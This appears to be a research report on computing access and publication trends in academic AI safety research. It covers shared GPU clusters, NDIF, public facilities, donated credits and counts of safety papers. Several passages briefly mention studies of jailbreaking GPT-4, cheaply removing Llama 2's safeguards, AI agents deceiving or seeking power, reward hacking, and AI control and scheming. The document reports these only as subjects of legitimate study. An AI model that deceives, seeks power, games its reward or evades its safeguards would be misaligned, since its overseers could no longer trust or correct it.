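The best-known shared cluster for safety research belongs to the Center for AI Safety, which offers free use of 256 A100 GPUs and has a team to help users. That is 64 times what a typical academic could use in 2024. The cluster can supply 2.24 million GPU-hours a year (256 × 8,760), worth about $4.1 million at the rate of $1.85 per GPU-hour used earlier. Training the 21 small language models would take four GPUs more than a year, but the whole cluster could do it in about six days.

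The center lists about 16 professors it supports, including two each at Berkeley and Stanford and others at Cambridge, ETH Zurich and the Korean institute KAIST. One of the roughly 50 projects it lists found an automatic way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other systems. Another produced a lie detector that asks a language model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie. A third tested whether AI agents deceive others or seek power in complex environments.

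Almost all of this research concerns AI safety in the broad sense, but some is far from alignment, such as two projects on detecting Android malware and flaws in software. The cluster also serves people outside universities, including the center's own researchers. Some of the work might have gone ahead without the cluster. One project showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to remove most of the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2, so an ordinary grant could have covered at least its central experiment.

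The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has opened its cluster to new outside users only if they have a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. On its undated application form, CAIS says it is not accepting applications, and that it had already been favouring professors because capacity was limited. The cluster therefore helps established groups much more than new professors who have yet to win a grant.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

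The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project of David Bau's group at Northeastern University, keeps large open-weight models loaded on its own GPUs and lets many researchers experiment on the same copy. NSF announced a $9 million grant for the project, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*.

Sharing one copy of a model is efficient because many experiments on its internals are very short. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, loading a model with 8 billion parameters took about six seconds, and running the experiment took a third of a second. The experiment copied activations from one prompt's run into another's to see which ones changed the answer. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the weights alone occupy 810 gigabytes and need at least 11 A100 GPUs. If 50 researchers each loaded a copy,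 they would need more than 500 GPUs, most of which would be idle while people read their results and wrote the next test.

Researchers start an NDIF experiment on their own computers, using a software library called NNsight. They download an outline of the model that contains its structure but not its weights, then write ordinary code that refers to particular layers. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is "The truth is the" and the code increases the activation of three of the model's neurons, which makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth".

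Before running this code, NNsight records the instructions as an "intervention graph", a list of which values to take from the model's calculation, what to do with them and where to put the results back. An instruction cannot use a late layer's output to change an earlier layer in the same pass, because the late output depends on the earlier layer.

The researcher's computer then sends the graph to NDIF, which passes it to the GPUs that hold the model. Every GPU receives the full set of instructions but handles only its own slice of the weights. The model processes the prompt as usual, and at each point named in the graph it carries out the researcher's instructions before moving on. NDIF sends back only the values the researcher asked to save. Changes made during the run don't alter the stored weights, so the next person gets the original model.

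The deception probe described earlier would suit this system. The student might save one list of activations from a single layer of Llama 3.1 405B for each of 4,000 prompts. Each list has 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, so the dataset would be about 131 megabytes, which is small enough for the student to train the probe on a laptop.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with alternatives. Sending an experiment over the internet added a roughly constant delay, so the smallest models ran faster on a researcher's own machine, if it was suitable, but NDIF was faster from about 3 billion parameters upwards. NDIF was also faster than Petals, a system in which volunteers each host a few layers of a model, because Petals has to send activations back to the user's computer to be changed. Anthropic's internal tool, Garçon, lets its researchers run any code they like, which makes it unsafe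 for them to share a copy of a model, so each researcher needs a separate one.

NDIF has little hardware for a national facility. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists 32 Nvidia GPUs, with eight H200s in one machine and 24 older A40s split evenly across six others. The machines are at the University of Illinois's supercomputing centre. The H200 machine has about 1,130 gigabytes of GPU memory, which is enough for Llama 3.1 405B but only about half of what Amazon's 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo would need without compression. The largest models NDIF lists are Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, and DeepSeek R1, from early 2025, so their users are studying systems well behind the best open models of December 2026.

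Anyone can run the NNsight software on their own machines, but the free computing is for researchers and teachers with an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. People who cannot program can run experiments through a web page. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* claims users at more than 100 universities and laboratories. NDIF also counts over 110 published papers that used either NDIF or NNsight, though some may have needed only the free software.

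Most of this work is interpretability research, and much of it aims simply to understand how models work. The need for better tools was clear before NDIF opened. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 percent of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, even though far better open models were available by then. They suspect that engineering obstacles kept researchers from using the better models, but some researchers may have preferred small models because they are easier to understand.

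### Public facilities for all kinds of research

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the US government's effort to give researchers of all kinds the computing they need for AI. Allen and Taufer report that its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre is still working out how the permanent resource will operate.

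Allen and Taufer don't break the 900 teams down by subject, so the share that worked on safety is unclear. If even one in 20 did, the pilot would have supported 45 safety teams, nearly three times the number of professors on the Center for AI Safety's list. But those teams would have shared the machines with all the others, and the number of teams doesn't show how much computing each received.

National computing resources mostly serve universities that already do a lot of research. From 2014 to 2023, R1 universities, the top American category for research activity, had about 71 percent of the users and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures imply that an average R1 user consumed only about a fifth more than an average user elsewhere, so R1 universities' large share of computing time came mostly from having more users.

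This probably does little harm to the best-known alignment groups, since Berkeley, Stanford and MIT are all R1 universities. It is a bigger problem for a professor at a small college who wants to start working on safety and has no colleagues who know how to apply. Klyman and colleagues called for more public computing partly so that more institutions could take part in AI research, but free computing does not achieve this if only the usual universities use it. Gelles and colleagues had raised the same concern about heavy users in their survey.

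Britain has concentrated its public computing in a few very large machines, together called the AI Research Resource. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,400 Nvidia GH200 chips and is the country's most powerful computer, according to Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. Each GH200 contains a GPU of the same generation as the H100, which is about twice as fast as an A100. On that basis, 2.4 percent of Isambard-AI's time would match the Center for AI Safety's whole cluster.

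It is unclear how much of that time safety researchers receive. They compete with scientists who use AI to study medicine, climate and materials, many of whom also need large numbers of GPUs. The machine has about a third of 1 percent of the capacity that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2025, but a university group that wins enough time on it can train language models with several billion parameters.

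### Donated computing

Companies can also give researchers credits, which pay for a set amount of cloud computing. The largest such gift to an alignment programme before October 2026 was probably the £5 million in Amazon Web Services credits for the Alignment Project, reported in Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*. Divided equally among the 60 winners, the credits come to about £83,000 ($111,000) each, separate from their cash awards. At $3 per GPU-hour, that buys 37,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than four GPUs provide in a year. A typical academic could therefore double their computing for a year, or use 32 GPUs for seven weeks, which would be much harder to arrange with campus machines.

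In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab began offering credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) limits each grant to $50,000 and restricts the programme to safety research on open-weight models. Several of the suggested topics are close to alignment. One is why training a model on a narrow harmful task sometimes makes it behave badly in general. Another is when models learn to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, and whether there are early signs of this.

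The credits can pay for many experiments, since a small fine-tuning run on a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $200 in raw GPU time, although Tinker's own prices may be higher. The company also has a commercial interest in the results, because it had just released two open-weight models and wants to know how to stop people from removing such models' safeguards. The answer would also be useful to the public, but groups cannot use the grant to study a closed model or to repeat a training run from the beginning.

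The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit, runs a smaller scheme called *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which offers GPUs, office space and grants of typically $30,000 to $100,000 at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. It gives strong priority to people who will regularly work at one of the hubs, which suits independent researchers better than doctoral students with classes to attend. The scheme also covers subjects such as nanotechnology and brain emulation, so only part of it is for AI safety.

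### Nvidia's pledge

On October 14, 2026, Nvidia pledged $50 million worth of computing a year for five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, far more than any of these programmes had offered. Most of it is for the wider British research community, according to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026). The rest is for BOLD, the new Oxford-led laboratory; SOFAIR, its counterpart led by University College London; and Imperial College London, which will work on safety engineering and robotics.

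At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed throughout, one year's pledge would keep this many GPUs running all the time:

$50,000,000 ÷ ($3 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1,900 GPUs

The number of GPUs depends heavily on the price. It would be nearly 3,100 at the $1.85 hourly rate for reserved A100s, and about 950 at $6 an hour, which newer chips might cost. A smaller number of newer chips could still do more work. Even 950 GPUs would be nearly four times as many as the Center for AI Safety has. With 1,900, about 475 researchers could each have four GPUs all year, whereas McAleese counted only 131 people at university safety groups worldwide.

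Researchers cannot yet plan around Nvidia's commitment of $250 million in computing for AI safety research in the UK. Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not yet settled the suppliers, the technical design or the commercial terms, and had not disclosed how much each laboratory would receive. Nvidia's cloud partners in Britain will supply the computing, but EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that the partners had not yet been decided. Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026), published in Imperial's student newspaper, reports that a week after the announcement the college had not said which projects or departments would benefit.

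If Nvidia counts the computing in its $50 million gift at full retail price, the gift will provide fewer hours than a university could buy with the same money by negotiating a long contract. The gift's purpose is also narrower than AI safety as a whole. Tests of whether agents escape their restrictions clearly qualify, but work on the internals of ordinary chatbots may not, and alignment theory needs little computing. Some of the research will use OpenShell and Sentry, Nvidia's own security products for agents, so the company may gain free testing and publicity.

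| Resource | Capacity | Who can use it | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's cluster | 256 A100s | Existing users; few or no new ones | Almost all, widely defined |
| NDIF | 8 H200s and 24 A40s | Researchers and teachers with an American affiliation or collaborator | Mostly interpretability |
| NAIRR pilot | Unclear; about 900 teams supported | American researchers and educators | Unclear |
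| Isambard-AI | 5,400 GH200s | Researchers in many fields | Unclear |
| Alignment Project credits | £5m, or about 250 GPUs for one year | Winners of its grants | All, mainly alignment |
| Tinker credits | Up to $50,000 per grant | Safety researchers using open-weight models | All |
| Nvidia's pledge | $50m a year, or about 1,900 GPUs | BOLD, SOFAIR, Imperial and other British researchers | All, mainly AI agents |

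### What sharing has and has not solved

For groups that can get access, pooled computing has largely solved the problem of running and fine-tuning open-weight models. A student with a laptop can examine the internals of a 405-billion-parameter model through NDIF, and a student with a Tinker grant can fine-tune large models without owning a GPU. Before such services existed, both would have needed a dozen or more expensive chips and someone who knew how to connect them. The remaining obstacles are mostly eligibility, timing, and models that are too new or too large for the shared machines.

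Training frontier models is still far out of reach. A full year of Nvidia's pledge would give British researchers about 16.7 million GPU-hours for a single training run, an amount that the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus in March 2025 could provide in three and a half days. But the same pledge could support hundreds of experiments like the 21 small language models, which would let academics study how training data and methods affect a model's behaviour. Whether that is enough depends on how many of the effects also appear in much larger models.

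Sharing hardware also doesn't give researchers access to the insides of closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge this as a key limitation of NDIF, but they think companies could adopt the same design. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, a proposal from Bau's laboratory, points out that researchers can use NNsight to probe and alter a model without holding its weights. Such access resembles the interface that Casper and colleagues suggested for outside audits, and it would face the same security problems. A company would also have to want outsiders to examine its models.

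University groups also lack skilled engineers, because they cannot pay salaries with cloud credits. Judging by training tests by Khandelwal and colleagues, a professor with $100,000 in credits and no engineer could waste more than half of them on poorly chosen settings. NDIF reduces this waste by doing the engineering once for everyone, and the Center for AI Safety reduces it by employing support staff. A few engineers shared among all recipients of donated cloud computing could be worth more than another large gift of GPU-hours.

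Few of these resources are certain to last as long as a doctorate. NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. According to HigherGov, a database of government awards, NSF had raised its formal commitment to NDIF from $1.6 million to $6.2 million, leaving almost a third of the announced $9 million uncommitted. The Center for AI Safety's A100s were already a generation behind in 2024, and replacing them at that year's prices would have cost up to $6.4 million. Nvidia's support would last five years, long enough for a whole doctorate, but a student who started in autumn 2026 could not yet find out how to apply.

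## Whether academic safety research grew

Safety papers multiplied after 2022 despite the limits on computing and access. Their share of accepted papers at three leading machine learning conferences rose from 1 percent in 2022 to 8 percent in 2026. In a much broader count of all English-language AI research, the share was only 2 or 3 percent. University researchers probably wrote most of these safety papers, but nobody has published a count of university-led papers specifically on alignment.

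### A broad count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies, uses the broadest definition of AI safety research. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 AI safety articles published between 2018 and 2023. Yearly output grew 312 percent over the period, but AI research as a whole grew so fast that safety was still only about 2 percent of it.

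ETO counts research as AI safety if it focuses on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. That includes aligning systems with human values, coping with noisy data, explaining a system's decisions and reducing bias. It excludes philosophical arguments about what fairness means and most work on privacy. ETO made the definition broad on purpose, and warns that people with a narrower idea of safety may have different research in mind.

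To apply the definition, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety or not. A second person independently judged 256 of them, and the two judgements agreed 75 percent of the time. ETO then trained a program to imitate these judgements. According to ETO's *Documentation*, 73 percent of the articles the program labelled as safety in tests were correctly labelled, and it found 80 percent of all the safety articles. At those rates, the true total would be about 41,000 (45,000 × 0.73 ÷ 0.80). The error could be larger, because ETO drew some of its sample from safety-related conferences and workshops. Safety articles are rarer in AI research as a whole, so a larger share of the program's safety labels could be wrong.

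The newer tables in ETO's *AI safety*, which cover 2019 to 2024, list 11,829 articles with at least one American author. That is 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. American output grew 66 percent over the period and Chinese output grew 365 percent. Both growth rates may be too low, since ETO warns that its data for the most recent two years may be incomplete.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10 percent of AI research in those years. That implies a total of about 2 million AI articles, of which just under 3 percent were on safety. The number of articles on medical AI grew 213 percent, and the number on large language models grew 886 percent. Safety articles grew 312 percent over a slightly earlier period, faster than those on medical AI but much more slowly than those on large language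 models.

Universities publish the most safety articles. Carnegie Mellon leads with 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. Google (363) and Microsoft (326) are the only companies in the top ten. The ten most productive companies together published at most 1,787 articles, about 3 percent of the total. Company research is more influential than that share implies, since Google's articles average about 200 citations each and Carnegie Mellon's about 90.

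### Why the American share fell

ETO has published three editions of these figures, starting with *The state of global AI safety research*. The American share fell sharply each time.

| Years covered | All safety articles | American share | Chinese share | Articles with an American author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% | About 12,000 |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% | About 13,500 |
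| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 11,829 |

Between the second and third editions, ETO dropped Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7 percent of the publications in its dataset, according to its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. ETO found that the loss was fairly even across regions, so it should have had little effect on any country's share. ETO also corrected many authors' affiliations, which lowered some counts.

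Losing 7 percent would have cut the American total from 13,500 to about 12,600. The third edition also replaced 2018 with 2024, and because American output was growing, this should have raised the total again, by about 1,200 articles if growth was steady. The total would then have been 13,800, and the share 24 or 25 percent. The actual total was about 2,000 lower, most likely because of corrected affiliations. On this rough estimate, the new data account for a little over a third of the drop in share from 30 to 21 percent.

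The overhaul came after the second edition, so it cannot explain the earlier drop from 40 to 30 percent. Research grew faster in other countries, and ETO may have added many articles without a known country. In the newest edition, at least 43 percent of articles have no author whom ETO could place in any of the ten leading countries. The Chinese figures are uncertain too, since ETO covers only articles with an English title or abstract.

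American research also grew slowly outside safety. Research on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, grew only 28 percent in the United States between 2019 and 2024, compared with 268 percent in China. The falling American share of safety research is therefore weak evidence that American safety groups in particular were short of money.

### Two narrower counts

A 2026 count covers only the main machine learning conferences, with ICLR and ICML papers from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS papers from 2019 to 2025. A language model sorted all 55,794 accepted papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The classes are safety, which covers misalignment and the risks of frontier models; reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general work on capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper.

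| Conference year | Papers on safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The three conferences more than doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, but this explains little of the increase in safety papers. If safety had kept its 2022 share, the conferences would have accepted about 118 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744.

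Silva and Oduro (2026) used a similar definition in *Whose Safety?* and found almost the same trend. They counted safety papers among 69,290 papers at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of that year's papers) to 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent).

The two counts are not independent, because they cover some of the same conferences and both relied on language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Silva and Oduro checked their labels with a second company's model. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research or discard it in 98 percent of cases. They agreed on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper in 85 percent of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. Labeling errors of this kind could shift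 the totals considerably, but the error rate would have to change a great deal from year to year to produce a 38-fold increase.

Academic AI research as a whole grew much more slowly. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) sorted AI preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, by the type of institution their authors belonged to. The number of papers with only academic authors rose 2.4-fold, from 6,358 in 2022 to 15,027 in 2024, while the number with only industry authors rose 2.3-fold. The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose almost eightfold over the same two years.

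### Who wrote the papers

The three-conference count also covered links between safety papers and dedicated safety organisations or funders. Author affiliations and acknowledgments were searched for names on a fixed list, and a language model then checked each match. Five of the nine safety papers had such a link in 2019, compared with 150 of the 954 with available text (16 percent) in 2026.

Dedicated organisations and funders produced or funded far more papers than before, but they accounted for only 145 of the 945 extra papers. This fits Leech's 2020 prediction that ordinary academics would come to outnumber the dedicated community.

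The list separates the dedicated safety community from everyone else, and both sides include university groups. Some of the 150 linked papers were academic, because the list includes Mila, a Montreal institute with close ties to universities, and donors that support professors. The other 804 papers from 2026 did not all come from universities, because they also include any from companies or government laboratories missing from the list.

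The count of 150 is also a lower bound. The search covered only the first page and the start of the acknowledgments, so it could miss a mentor thanked in an appendix, for example. The people who made the count estimated that they had missed about 10 percent of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the number of linked papers only to about 167, or 17.5 percent. Including safety organisations not on the list could raise it further.

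MATS, a training programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led the most papers (48), followed by Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Mila's figure is probably too high, because the count sometimes credited it with leading papers that its members had only co-written or supervised. Counting every author's affiliation puts companies at the top, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

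Open Philanthropy was the most credited donor, named in 120 of the roughly 2,300 papers searched, or about 5 percent. The Long-Term Future Fund was named in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Some grantees may not have mentioned their grant, or may have mentioned it in a part of the paper that wasn't searched. Still, most of the growth probably came from researchers who relied on other money, such as ordinary government grants, university funds or company salaries.

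*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) came closest to comparing universities directly with companies. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from six American universities and five companies, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, 795 academic and 383 corporate. Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions reduced the totals to 438 and 255, so the universities had 63 percent.

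The sample includes only six universities and leaves out Cambridge, Oxford and every institution in Canada, so the companies' share would be smaller in a count of all universities. But the companies had more influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities, and Google DeepMind also published more safety papers than any of the six.

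### What counts as safety research

Estimates of the field's size before ChatGPT could differ more than a hundredfold depending on the definition of safety research. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped papers that cited one another and found eight groups with a large amount of safety-related work. These contained 15,197 papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which means teaching a system what people want from it. The largest group had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a system fail. By contrast, the three-conference count includes 66 safety papers for 2019 to 2021. Toner and Acharya covered more years and publications, and not every paper in their groups was relevant, but much of the difference comes from their broader definition of safety.

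People who want a broad definition of AI safety, such as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, think the field has grown steadily since 2016, including a lot of work on how a system can learn by trial and error without causing harm. People worried about losing control of very capable systems may accept that this work is useful but doubt that it addresses their problem.

Others object that the narrow definition leaves out some harms. Silva and Oduro adopted it in order to criticise it, arguing that it treats racism as a lesser problem than hypothetical catastrophes. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Several papers that found that toxic-language filters harm speakers of African American English were classed as ethics, although the filters are themselves safety measures. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the sorting rules made this result more likely, since they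 usually put social bias in language models in the ethics class. They therefore also checked the words each paper used to describe racial harm, and found that only three of 254 papers on race described it in terms of safety.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. They counted 6,442 papers at twelve conferences, of which 2,874 were on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. Some ethics researchers argue that work on distant risks diverts money and attention from present harms, while some engineers find calls for justice too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller think the camps need each other. They also note the criticism, known as "safetywashing",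 that researchers treat a good test score as if it showed that a system respects human values.

How safety research is defined affects any judgement about university groups. Under ETO's definition, a professor who studies bias in medical software belongs to a thriving field, but the narrow counts exclude such work. Most of ETO's 45,000 articles come from researchers outside alignment groups, so the total doesn't show that those groups are doing well.

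### Whether more papers mean enough resources

Some of the growth reflects a change of labels. Silva and Oduro count a paper on defending an image classifier against attacks as reliability research, but one on defending a language model as safety research. If a group worked on image classifiers in 2021 and moved to chatbots in 2024, its work would appear as new safety research even if its methods and budget had barely changed. ETO counts both kinds of work, which may partly explain why its broad measure of safety rose much less as a share of AI research. However, its growth figures for all countries stop in 2023, just before the sharpest rise at the conferences.

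Relabelling cannot explain most of the increase. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 584 are on adversarial robustness and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Another 657 are on interpretability, and some of that work would also have happened without any concern about safety. Excluding the first group leaves 1,744 papers, and excluding both leaves 1,087, compared with nine safety papers of every kind in 2019.

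Researchers may also have chosen subjects they could afford. Interpretability is the largest subject in both narrow counts, and studies of small models' internals can cost a few dollars. In Silva and Oduro's count, 94 percent of safety papers relied on automatic measurements, while about 1 percent studied people. A group with four GPUs can easily run automatic tests on open-weight models. The growth in such papers is therefore consistent with either a shortage of computing or a sufficient supply.

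Alignment training was the second-largest subject at the three conferences, with 457 papers. These experiments change a model's weights, which usually takes more compute than reading its activations. That is some evidence that topics needing little compute did not replace all other work, though the training runs could still be small. None of the counts included how much compute each paper used.

Joint papers with companies are a third possible source of resources, but collaboration with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot explain most of the growth. The three companies appear on at most 232 papers, about one in ten. Google DeepMind led only 42 of the 107 papers on which its researchers appeared, so they usually joined projects led from elsewhere. Such a partner could give a professor computing power or access that no grant would buy, and collaboration may matter more for the most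 ambitious papers.

Company papers are easy to miss as well. In *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, the researchers manually corrected a language model's sorting of papers, but a reader still thought they had missed some of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open database of research, so they collected them from the company's website.

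### Subjects that are nearly absent

Some of the subjects most closely tied to loss of control hardly appear at the conferences. The three-conference count included nine papers on AI control and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior. It also included 34 on scheming and deception and 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities. In Silva and Oduro's count, control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together made up 28 of 2,182 papers, or 1.3 percent.

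Lack of access to frontier models could be part of the reason, especially for work on scheming. However, a university group can study control using an open-weight model as the untrustworthy system, so lack of access is unlikely to explain why there are only nine papers.

The counting methods are another reason these subjects are nearly absent. Each paper could have only one main subject, so a paper on supervising an untrustworthy model might count as monitoring. Both counts leave out workshops, reports and blog posts, where much of this research appears. Silva and Oduro also excluded the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where tests of dangerous capabilities would naturally be published. Researchers may also keep some work on biological weapons private. The near absence of these subjects shows that mainstream conferences publish little about them, but it is weaker evidence about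 how much work universities do on them.

### The value of broad academic work

Defenders of academia reply that research can be useful for alignment without aiming at it. The most cited paper by far in Toner and Acharya's groups of interpretability papers was a 2014 study by Zeiler and Fergus, then at New York University, who developed a way to see what happens inside networks that classify images. Research on adversarial examples also began with image classifiers, years before today's chatbots existed. Its central technique, using a model's weights to find a harmful input, later helped researchers get around language models' safeguards.

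*You should go to ML conferences*, an essay for the alignment community, makes a similar case about newer work. About a third of the best-paper awards at one ICML went to papers relevant to safety or alignment. The essay's guess is that conferences contain two to three times as much practical safety research as the community's own forums and other channels, but it says readers must sift through even more irrelevant material to find it.

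This is a good reason for alignment groups to read widely and for donors to support professors who do not use the word "alignment". But, as with Leech's estimate, we can learn little from it about the alignment groups' own funding. The benefit may also depend on those groups, since someone has to notice a useful method and test whether it works on the new problem.

### University papers on alignment

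None of these counts separates out university-led papers on alignment itself. ETO can identify universities but mixes alignment with many other topics. The three-conference count separates papers by subject but identifies only the organisations on its list. Strauss and colleagues separate universities from companies and treat alignment as one of eight categories, but their definition of alignment includes making models helpful and functional, which covers much ordinary product development.

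The three conferences had 696 papers over eight years on alignment training, scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check), scheming, control, model organisms and theories of ideal agents, or 30 percent of their safety papers. Universities wrote 63 percent of the safety and reliability papers in Strauss and colleagues' sample. If universities wrote the same share of the 696, that would be roughly 440 papers.

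The true number could be well above or below 440. Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrate on alignment more than universities do, so the academic share of these papers may be lower than 63 percent. But their sample had only six universities, and the conferences accept papers from hundreds, so the academic share could also be much higher. Alignment training also includes work meant mainly to make chatbots more useful.

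A better count is possible without new data collection, because the three-conference project has published its list of papers and their labels. Recording where the first and last authors of the 696 papers worked would show how many papers universities led each year, since in machine learning the first author usually does most of the work and the last author usually supervises it. Asking these authors how much computing they used and which experiments they had to leave out would help show whether their groups had enough resources for the work they wanted to do.
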